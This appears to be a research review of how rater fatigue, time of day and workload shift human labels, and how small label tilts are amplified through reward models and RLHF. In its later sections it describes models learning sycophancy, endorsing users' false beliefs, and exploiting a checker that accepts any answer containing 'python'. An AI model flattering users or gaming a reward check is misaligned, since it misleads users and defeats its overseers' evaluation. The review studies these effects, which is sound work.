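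They predicted how much work each patient would require from what was known on arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's score. For each decision, they then added up the predicted work for the doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes. Patients arrive unpredictably and the department assigns them to doctors more or less at random, so the same doctor sees similar patients under light and heavy loads. They also controlled for the time of day, the time within the shift and the load earlier in the shift. The Swedish study did nearly the reverse, comparing nurses who were handling the same kind of call but had already done very different amounts of work.

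In the busiest fifth of situations, doctors ordered 19% more of the 25 most common tests than in the quietest fifth, and 16% fewer of the rarer, more targeted ones. They also spent 23% less time editing the patient's notes. Orders for medication, which need less thought, did not change. The same doctor was 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. The extra patients were healthier than those doctors usually admit, which suggests that the doctors were being cautious.

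Handel and colleagues interpret this as doctors replacing thought with tests when their attention is stretched. Part of the effect may come from having less time for each patient. Either way, the pressure consistently pushed doctors towards common tests and the cautious option, and the researchers did not attribute the effect to hours already worked.

The hospital study by Kruer and colleagues provides weaker support than it seems to. They followed 43 doctors who usually worked about seven days in a row, and noted any day with a questionable prescription, a possibly unnecessary transfusion or scan, or a patient whose blood sugar fell too low. The odds of such a day did not rise significantly with each consecutive day worked (odds ratio 1.02 per day, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09), but they rose by 10.7% with each additional patient.

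A doctor with 14 patients also has one more patient who could have an event than a doctor with 13. At least one event occurred on 23% of the days. If each patient's risk were the same however busy the doctor was, an extra patient would raise the odds of such a day by about 9%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of workload could therefore come from the number of patients, without any increase in the risk to each one. Counting the hours in which a rater made at least one mistake creates the same problem, because a rater who labels more comparisons per hour will have more such hours at the same error rate.

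Handel and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it leaves out the patient whose care is being studied. A rater normally has only one comparison open at a time, so the nearest equivalents to a doctor's load would be very long replies or a deadline that leaves little time for each comparison. If these are more common late in a shift, a log will show a trend that looks like fatigue, and more breaks may do little to remove it. Handel and colleagues considered a different remedy for the emergency department, which was to assign patients with each doctor's current load in mind. They calculated that this would lead to fewer, better-targeted tests and fewer admissions, with the same doctors on duty and the same number of patients each.

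## Time and fatigue effects measured in paid raters

Microsoft pays many people to score Bing's search results, and the times of their scores are the best evidence on how paid raters' judgements change over the day. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found that raters scored web pages lower at night than by day, and slightly higher as a session went on. They don't report checking whether the pages scored at different hours were equally good. Much less evidence exists on people who compare language models' replies, and apparently none on whether the time of day affects those comparisons.

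### Bing's scores by local hour

The raters judged how well a web page answered a search, considering qualities such as its authority and how recent it was. They chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect", which the team converted to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. Bing audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects in raters with less training and more incentive to hurry.

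The analysis covered several hundred raters in almost 20 combinations of language and region, with about 10,000 scores for each local hour. Hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. They were lowest between 2:00 and 6:00, and highest in the morning and early afternoon. This variation matters because two versions of Bing's search engine usually differ by a few points at most.

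Those two figures seem to be raw averages, so they would also reflect which raters were working at each hour. The team therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each rater their own baseline, and the hour still made a difference. The next table shows what share of labels would have to move up one category to produce each of the study's main results.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Labels moving up one category |
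|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest local hour | 6.5 | 26% |
| Lowest and highest day of the week | 2.2 | 9% |
| Start of a session and one hour later | 1.1 | 4% |
| Rater at the lower quartile and rater at the upper quartile | 15 | 60% |

The weekly pattern varied by region. Raters in the United States gave sharply higher scores at weekends, while those in Spain gave very low ones on Mondays. Body clocks are unlikely to explain these differences, so habits and working arrangements probably matter too.

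### Whether night raters saw the same pages

Giving each rater a baseline deals fairly well with the possibility that harsher people work at night, but it doesn't correct for differences between the pages rated at night and those rated by day. The software randomised pages within a session only among those available at the time, and which pages were available could depend on the hour. If an engineer in Seattle released a batch at 18:00, raters in Madrid could start on it at 3:00 and finish it before their colleagues woke up. Suppose the pages in such batches deserved scores 15 points lower than other pages, and made up 40% of the night's work and 10% of the day's. Night scores would then average 4.5 points lower even if every rater judged every page correctly.

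This worry is realistic. Thomas and colleagues warn that raters may score a baseline version of the search engine some time before an experimental one, because the experimental version returns pages that nobody has labelled yet. They kept only labels for production-quality versions, which should reduce the differences between batches but not remove them. Having raters score the same pages at several times of day would help show whether the remaining differences matter. The paper recommends some overlap of this kind, along with releasing competing jobs at the same time, but doesn't report such a check for its own hourly results.

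The statistical evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the model seems to treat each rater's labels as independent after adjusting for that rater's baseline. If some raters had bad nights, the real uncertainty would be larger than reported.

An episode from April 2021 controls better for the material. One of Bing's quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The drop came mainly from raters in a small number of countries. A real fall in search quality is unlikely, because neither the rating system nor the workload had changed and the score returned to normal when Bing collected more labels.

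The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival, which many people observed in most of the worst-affected countries. The team suspects that some raters were tired or hungry, but did not interview them. The festival could also have changed who was working that week. It is unclear from the paper whether the festival involved fasting. If it did, the effect is the opposite of what Mehmood and colleagues found in court, where fasting judges became more lenient.

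### Scores within a session

Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a run of labels with no gap of more than an hour. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour within a session, or by 0.013 points per label. The two figures are consistent if a rater scored about 84 pages an hour. Consecutive scores also grew closer together, and each label took on average 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

The team attributes this to fatigue. Checking a page for expertise, geographical fit and other qualities takes effort, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that the page is adequate. In the terms used earlier, sensitivity β would fall and a shift b would push scores upwards. The team also mentions that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click, which would help explain why scores rose rather than fell.

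Practice would make raters faster too, though it wouldn't obviously make them more generous. A more troublesome alternative is that raters keep going while the pages are good and easy to judge. The sessions that reach a third hour would then be the ones with better pages, so late scores would be higher even if no one got tired. Glöckner used a simulation to raise the same problem about the parole hearings.

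A rater who has just started a scoring session may already have spent hours on other work, such as transcribing speech. Across Bing's whole labelling platform, only 28% of raters stuck to a single kind of task in a day.

Scores rose during daytime sessions, most steeply at 8:00 and 17:00, and fell during late-night sessions. The paper reports the steepest slopes as "23 times higher" but doesn't state the baseline. If the baseline were the average slope of 1.09 points, scores would rise by a whole category every hour, so I would trust only the directions of these effects.

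The direction of the hourly pattern is hard to explain by fatigue alone. If tired raters assume that a page is fine, they should also do so at 4:00. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may explain the pattern, since other research has found people less cheerful overnight. Low mood could outweigh the generosity of tired raters, but nobody measured these raters' mood.

The first label in a session also influences the labels after it. The second label is more likely than later ones to match the first, and the influence fades after about ten labels. When the first label was "bad", later labels in the session were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad". Because a break starts a new session, it can change the labels that follow even if the rater was never tired.

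### Who is working at each hour

Stable differences between raters were much larger than any of the time or fatigue effects. After controlling for the hour of day, raters at the lower and upper quartiles differed by 15 points, more than twice the full swing over the day. In the model of session length, individual raters' baselines ranged from 7 to 79.

A modest change in the workforce could therefore look like a change in judgement. If, at night, a quarter of the labels came from raters at the lower quartile instead of raters at the upper quartile, the average would fall by 3.75 points, about as much as Bing's scores fell at their lowest hour. Bing could allow for this because its data showed who had produced each label. Without rater identifiers, an analyst could not tell whether the workforce or the raters' judgement had changed.

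Evidence on how online workforces change over the day is limited. The Mechanical Turk study of daily samples mentioned earlier found no significant demographic differences by posting time. Arechar and colleagues found that people who took part at night or at weekends had done fewer online studies, and that those who took part at night were less conscientious. Yet the groups behaved much the same in the experiments. A project that recruits around the clock may get a different mix of people at night, but we can't assume that they will label differently.

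Raters also differ when they compare two texts instead of scoring one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering. Individual students preferred that story in 37% to 80% of pairs.

In the paper's statistical models, the typical variance between raters is 0.38 on the same scale as b, a standard deviation of about 0.6. If an average rater would choose the reasoning model's story half the time, a rater one standard deviation above average would choose it 65% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below would choose it 35% of the time. If those two raters worked different shifts, the logged preference rate would differ by 30 points between shifts even though neither rater had changed their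 mind.

### Falling agreement over a ten-week project

Labels can also change over weeks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracked three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May.

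The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. With five possible labels, the share of cases in which two raters agree is 0.2 + 0.8κ. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, so agreement between two raters fell from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the drop came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The raters' average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the increase was consistent for only two of the three raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe this as labelling on autopilot, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. With the corpus's overall mix of labels, tweets in random order would give runs averaging about 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.85, even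 if the raters read every word.

Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came early, while agreement was still high. Raters spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three raters labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The paper suggests that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

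A simpler possibility is that the raters talked while they worked at first. The three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they were moving through the list almost in step. According to the paper, they worked independently and could not see each other's labels. But three students from the same university who keep pace this closely may be sitting in the same room, where a few spoken remarks would be enough to produce near-perfect agreement. The later decline in agreement could then partly reflect that they stopped working together.

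Later batches were also spread over more time. The seventh took a month and ran into the end of the semester, and the first and last labels on a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. Academic pressure, fatigue and diverging standards could all have lowered agreement. The study had no repeated items, so we can't tell whether each rater became less consistent or only diverged from the others. It also didn't analyse the hour of the day.

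A smaller project found that one rater's labels changed between days but not within a day. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, such as "rather than" constructions, judging, among other things, whether each was annoying. The items appeared in random order, in two batches labelled on different days. One rater called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but the rate was flat within each batch. Growing tiredness would have produced a trend within the batches, so a change in the rater's standard seems more likely. The team had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, which might have influenced that standard.

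### Raters who contradict themselves

When one person rates the same item twice, differences between people or items can't explain a change in the label. Search researchers have collected such repeat ratings by accident, because some of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) test collections for search engines contain near-identical copies of documents. In a 2011 study by Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, summarised by Thomas and colleagues, raters gave the second copy a different relevance label 15–24% of the time. In some collections, but not all, labels changed more often when more time had passed between the two ratings.

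Raters have also been retested on pairs of AI replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons. They kept their first choice 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports a similar figure for five professional raters who repeated some pairwise choices after a week.

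| Task | Time between judgements | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of near-identical documents (TREC) | Varied | 76–85% |
| Label given to an example of antithesis (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*) | Within the same project | 76% and 84% |
| Better of two replies, own queries (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Three days | 68% |
| Better of two replies, professional raters (Du) | One week | 73% |

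The rows are not strictly comparable. In the three-day test, for example, participants could declare a tie the second time, which counted as a change. The question raters are asked also matters. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two replies were, rather than which was better, and their answers were stable after a substantial delay.

Ordinary noise would produce changes of mind like these even if passing conditions such as tiredness had no effect. Suppose a rater has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability q each time. The chance of the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)², so the three-day self-agreement of 68% corresponds to q = 0.8.

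A directional shift would barely show up in self-agreement either. If this rater leaned toward longer replies (b = 0.5) on the second occasion only, and the longer reply was the favourite in half of the pairs, the rater would choose the longer reply 58% of the time instead of 50%, but self-agreement would fall only from 68% to 67%. To detect such a shift, an analyst has to look at which way the answers changed. In the antithesis project, this check showed that one rater's labels had moved into "annoying" three times and out of it four times, which gives no sign of a shift.

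### Harm ratings and the 18.6% figure

Judgements about harm and offence might be especially sensitive to a rater's mood. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that on some days they might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and mark a tweet as not hate speech. Another said they had needed to leave the computer about every half-hour during earlier hate-speech work. These are two people's accounts, and I know of no good measurement of how often the same rater changes a moral or toxicity judgement between sessions.

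*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of live conversations with language models, in which the same person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these cases because the ratings differed, so we can't tell from them how often people change their minds. Most of the cases also had nothing to do with morality.

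For harm, the team used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the team looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, 17% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of those raters may have seen a real difference in the wording.

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the team took how much each rater's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent. But a careful rater who distinguishes between a mild privacy question and a dangerous one, rating them 20 and 90, would also get a high ratio.

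The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. Part of the link may be arithmetic, since the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything in a harmful theme above 95 can't vary much within that theme.

The team also simulated panels of five raters. Compared with using all raters, drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the halves were chosen at random, which we would need for comparison. The choice of raters affects harm labels, but these results don't link the changes to time of day or time on task.

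### Time on task in comparisons of model replies

No published study appears to have tested whether the time of day changes which of two model replies a rater prefers. Time on task has received slightly more attention. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) say in *Same Words, Different Judgments* that they were the first to examine it for preference labels. Their experiment mainly compared reading replies with hearing them. Each of 94 participants rated both replies in 20 pairs from 1 to 100 and chose a winner.

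Ratings did not change significantly over the 20 pairs, although participants got faster. In the text group, the last comparison took roughly 40% less time than the first. Broukhim and colleagues attribute the speedup to practice and conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable.

I think that conclusion is too confident. The text comparisons took 79 seconds on average, so a full session lasted under half an hour. The estimates are also imprecise. For the audio group, the 95% confidence interval includes drifts of up to about 3.5 points in either direction between the first pair and the last. Bing's scores would have drifted by less than half a point in the time the text group took, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

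More importantly, the researchers tested the level of the ratings, which can rise or fall for both replies without changing which one is preferred. Longer text replies got higher ratings in this experiment, so the researchers could have checked whether that advantage grew over the session, but their model includes length and position in the session without an interaction between them.

Du reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for pairwise choices, which looks like a more direct result. But Du doesn't explain in the results how quality was measured, and only five people made those choices, so I would not use the number to plan shifts.

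Rating speed is not a reliable measure of quality. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of paired replies so that raters had to reveal it with the mouse, which recorded what they read. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Raters tended to agree less when they read for longer, probably because hard choices take more time, and to agree more when they went back to reread a reply. They also tended to skip the later parts of replies, which could plausibly get worse with fatigue, but each person judged only ten pairs, probably too few to test this.

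Without measurements, some researchers have assumed the effects. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates raters with different chronotypes, moods and levels of fatigue in order to choose who should label next. In one example, the simulation assumes that a rater's performance falls by 2% at each fatigue threshold.

Bing's raters compared about 5,000 pairs of search result pages, ten times per pair, with each page on the left half the time. Being on the left raised a page's share of preferences by about 2%. In a separate test with untrained raters, 32% preferred a page with a garish green background when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. The paper does not break down either result by hour or by time in the session, so we can't tell from it whether raters favor the left-hand option more as they tire.

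## How shifted labels change a reward model and the model trained on it

Bing's raters became more generous during a session when scoring single pages. If people comparing chatbot replies did the same, both replies in a pair would gain equally and the preference labels would stay the same. A rater's state systematically shifts the labels only if it changes how much weight the rater gives to some feature, such as length, warmth, refusal or agreement with the user. This shift may be small in the labels, but the training that follows can enlarge it.

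### What cancels in a comparison

The value that a rater in state s puts on reply i can be written as:

V(i) = c(s) + β(s)·r(i) + w(s)·x(i)

Here r(i) is the quality of the reply and x(i) is how much it has of some feature, say length. The rater's general generosity is c(s), the rater's sensitivity to quality is β(s), and w(s) is the weight the rater gives to length beyond whatever it adds to quality. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two values:

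P(rater chooses A) = σ(β(s)·(r(A) − r(B)) + w(s)·(x(A) − x(B)))

The generosity term no longer appears. The directional shift b from the earlier formula is now w(s)·(x(A) − x(B)). This is zero whenever the two replies are equally long, no matter how tired the rater is.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reaches matching conclusions about reward models in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's false beliefs. Training a reward model uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect training. The reward model can learn to prefer agreement only from pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the user.

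Changes in a rater's generosity don't cancel out if raters score replies one at a time and at different hours. If a developer then pairs a reply scored in the morning with one scored in the evening, a change in generosity looks like a difference in quality. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated raters whose scores were consistently up to two points too high or too low, and found that a model trained to predict the scores performed worse with this bias than with random noise. The bias would have cancelled out if each simulated rater had compared replies in pairs.

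### Lower sensitivity and screen position

If fatigue halves β in every label and changes nothing else, the reward model ranks replies in the same order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. Reinforcement learning then weighs these scores against a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. Halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling λ, so a developer who adjusts λ until the trained model behaves well may correct for tired raters without knowing it.

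Fatigue can change which reply a reward model prefers if the tired labelling falls mostly on certain prompts. Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.8 when rested. In the morning they label casual chat, where the replies differ mainly in clarity. At the end of the day, when they are half as sensitive to both qualities, they label medical prompts, where the replies differ mainly in accuracy. A reward model that applies the same weights everywhere would learn about 0.5 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity. If one reply is a unit more accurate than another but a unit less clear, rested raters would favour it by 0.2, while the reward model would favour the other reply by 0.3, even though no rater ever gave clarity more weight than accuracy. A large reward model can learn different weights for different topics, which would limit the damage, but it also generalises from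 one topic to another.

A habit of picking the left-hand reply is less of a problem when replies are placed at random. It adds b to the log-odds (the number inside σ in the formula) of choosing a reply on the left and subtracts b for a reply on the right, and the two cases are equally common. With b = 0.5, a reply that is one unit better wins 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right. The average is 72%, compared with 73% for a rater with no such habit, so the only lasting effect is that labels are slightly less sensitive to differences in quality. Two equally good replies still win half the time each. If the software instead always put the newest model's reply on the left, the reward model would learn to score that model's style higher.

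### From three percentage points to a different model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace a directional shift in labels through each stage of training. They consider distress rather than time of day, and suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from other jobs, such as reviewing violent material, or from distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves. They have no measurements from preference raters, and their evidence on strain comes mainly from content moderation. But their arithmetic applies to any state that pushes choices in a consistent direction.

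Let f be the fraction of labels that raters produce in the altered state, and δ the increase in their chance of choosing a certain kind of reply. If the chance is otherwise p, the average over all labels is:

(1 − f)·p + f·(p + δ) = p + fδ

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 0.53 to 0.47. A reward model that fits this average exactly raises the score of that kind of reply, relative to the alternative, by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that these values of f and δ are illustrative.

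Raters who share an employer and a schedule may shift together. This would leave the average at 0.53 but make it harder to measure, because each label would be less informative. The correlation reduces the information in a sample by a factor called the design effect, which is 1 + (n − 1)ρ for groups of n raters whose labels have a correlation of ρ. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters supply about as much information as 48 independent ones.

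The last stage is reinforcement learning. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength λ produces each reply in proportion to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score/λ). A score advantage of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ). The table shows the effect on a model that starts out producing two kinds of reply equally often. The last column uses a somewhat larger tilt from the nurse study below.

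| Penalty strength (λ) | Favoured reply, if raters chose it 53% of the time | Favoured reply, if raters chose it 54.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 97% |

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the raters' tilt, and weaker penalties exaggerate it. Direct preference optimization has an equivalent setting, commonly set to 0.1. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used 0.5. Real training only approximates the theoretical optimum, so the table indicates only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

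The same exponent also magnifies differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a reply that is better by a full unit gains a factor of about 22,000, compared with 3.3 for a shift of 0.12. The shift therefore decides the outcome only between replies of nearly equal quality. A model could become noticeably wordier or warmer while losing almost nothing that raters would recognise as quality. The effect also depends on the starting model, since a factor of 3.3 raises a habit from 50% of replies to 77%, but from 1% to only 3%.

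The study of Swedish telephone nurses gives an analogy for how large the change in labels might be. Its data were compatible with urgency ratings rising by up to about d = 0.10 by the end of a shift. That is about a seventh of a point on the nurses' five-point scale, which a clinic could reasonably ignore. Multiplying d by π/√3 converts it to 0.18 in log-odds, enough to move an even choice from 50% to 54.5%. If preference labels had the same tilt, a model trained at λ = 0.1 would give the favoured reply 86% of the time instead of 50%.

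This calculation is an analogy rather than an estimate. The nurses rated calls one at a time, whereas preference labels compare replies. A general rise in urgency would cancel out in a comparison unless only one of the replies recommended seeing a doctor. The figure is also the upper end of an interval that includes zero, and the calculation assumes that every label comes from the end of a shift. If half of them did, the tilt would be 52.3% and the trained model would reach about 71%. Even so, an effect too small to matter in a clinic could matter when training a model on preference labels.

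### Evidence that small tilts carry over

Shapira and colleagues tested the last step, how a reward model's scores affect a language model's behaviour. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the endorsing replies had scored higher on average, sycophancy rose with the number of replies to choose from, while on the other prompts it fell.

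They also show that the direction depends on the average log-odds across the relevant pairs, not on how often raters choose the agreeing reply. If raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. A rater state that adds b to the log-odds of every such pair raises the average by b. This shift would therefore matter most on prompts where the scores were already close to even. The team couldn't tell where the existing tilt came from because they had no information about the raters' condition.

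*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to linking labels with scores. In a sample of the training data for four reward models, raters preferred the reply with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one reply had any, almost the same tilt as in the nurse analogy. The team then rewrote replies to create pairs that differed mainly in jargon. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of these pairs, while the reward models did so in 47.5%. The small tilt in the labels may not have caused this gap. In ordinary replies jargon often comes with real expertise, which the rewritten pairs would have held fixed, and the people in the test were not the original raters.

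Their attempted remedy provides better causal evidence. They trained the reward models further on 1,000 examples, including 750 in which a jargon-heavy version lost. The rate at which the models preferred jargon fell by 26 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 39). The original dataset had about 80,000 pairs, so a small set of labels can change a reward model substantially if they all favor the same kind of response. A fatigue effect would be more diluted, because most labels would be unaffected and the rest would only tend to shift in one direction.

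### What the reward model does with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose definition of hidden context covers rater state, proved that a reward model ranks replies by Borda count when its training data leaves out something that affects the labels. Borda count is a voting rule that, here, scores each reply by its average chance of beating the other replies. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden influence adds the same kind of random error to every reply, as when fatigue only makes raters erratic.

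The guarantee no longer holds if fatigue makes some replies harder to judge than others. For example, a long reply might be worth 1.2, a good short one 1, and ten mediocre short ones 0 each. If tired raters misjudge short replies by a typical error of 1 and long replies by 2, the long reply still beats the good short one 54% of the time. But it beats each mediocre reply only 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the good short one, so its Borda count is lower (0.69 against 0.73). The reward model would therefore rank the good short reply first. The extra noise lowers the scores of good long replies and raises those of bad ones, and collecting more labels would not correct this.

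Borda count also does not reflect how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor replies that leave out the grants, although the students who need them would benefit greatly. Alertness could divide raters in a similar way. Suppose a reply contains a dangerous dosage error. Alert raters, who supply 40% of the labels, notice it and consider the reply 10 units worse than a safe one. Tired raters miss it and consider the reply 1 unit better. On average it is 3.4 units worse, yet it wins 60% of the comparisons if everyone picks the reply that seems better. If raters instead chose with Bradley-Terry randomness, the safe reply would win about 56% of the time, a narrower margin than the danger warrants.

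Another of their theorems shows that no method using only the outcomes of comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited labels. To do so, a method would also need information about the hidden context or assumptions about how that context works.

Distributional preference learning can partly detect hidden influences on labels. It gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, and these ranges are used to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for labels on helpfulness and 0.77 for labels on harmlessness, but 0.53 when the two sets were mixed without marking which labels came from which. A low r² doesn't identify the hidden influence, and an effect of the hour would probably be too small to show up. If that effect, b, is 0.5 in a quarter of the labels and zero in the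 rest, its variance is about 0.05, compared with about 3.3 for the ordinary randomness in a single Bradley-Terry choice.

### How much random error training tolerates

Gao and colleagues tested something very close to a loss of sensitivity. They trained small language models on labels from simulated raters. One type of rater chose between replies according to σ(Δr/γ), which is the earlier formula with β = 1/γ and no directional shift. Halving β raised the share of wrong labels from about 20% to 30%. While that share stayed below 30%, each 10-point increase lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Two other kinds of random error did similar harm. These results suggest that a modest loss of sensitivity would be tolerable if the labels were otherwise accurate, but could do much more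 harm if many were already wrong.

A reward model's accuracy may not show all the damage from wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. But the correlation between the models' scores and reply length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are half swapped no longer favour long replies, so the correlation must have come from the reward model or the way it learned. If other training runs show the same effect, carelessness among raters could by itself produce a model that prefers longer replies.

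Agreement between raters does not reliably predict how well the trained model performs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run using labels from people or from software. The human and software labels did not need to agree closely to produce similar performance, and training only on examples with high agreement did not meaningfully improve it.

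Results vary more for automatic checkers, which reward a model for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with up to 30% of rewards corrupted as with none. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of corruption, with measurable losses at 20–30%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces much of this kind of disagreement to the type of error. In *Noisy Data*, the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, so they rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

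### Errors that follow a pattern

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors shrink the learning signal, much as a lower β does. A checker's constant tendency to accept wrong answers cancels out because training compares several replies to the same prompt. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In one experiment they describe, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

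A shift in preference labels is unlikely to cause a collapse like that. In the same experiment, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because correct answers earned more reward. Any substantial gain in quality would likewise outweigh a length bonus of 0.12. A gradual drift in style is more likely, and it is harder to notice than a collapse.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, studied labeling errors that depend on the content of a preference pair. They reversed the labels of pairs with particular characteristics, such as certain lengths, and then applied direct preference optimization. On one dataset, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the trained model's win rate against its starting version fell much further, from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of the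 labels reversed and was about 64% with 40% reversed, so the drop to 34% may be larger than usual.

The proposed correction estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and discounts it accordingly. With 40% of the labels reversed on the second dataset, it kept accuracy at 71%, compared with 52% for the standard method. The estimate used reply length, which had also helped determine the simulated errors. A developer could add the rater's local hour to this estimate if it had been recorded.

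The simulation reversed labels regardless of which reply was longer, so these reversed labels still differ from those of a rater who leans towards long replies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) attributes random labels partly to fatigue and also tests a "systematic shift" in the strength of preferences, but each shifted label is equally likely to move one step up or down, so the shift favours neither long nor short replies. Results like these can't establish how well a reward model would withstand a small, consistent bias towards one kind of reply.

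Cleaning labels may not help much either. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, name cognitive fatigue as one source of inconsistent labels, though they don't measure it. In public datasets, the software they used flagged 4% of labels in HelpSteer as suspicious, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Such flags can also catch genuine differences of opinion. Their training method ignores labels that conflict with those on similar replies. When they added artificial errors to HelpSteer, the method reduced the reward model's squared prediction error by about a quarter.

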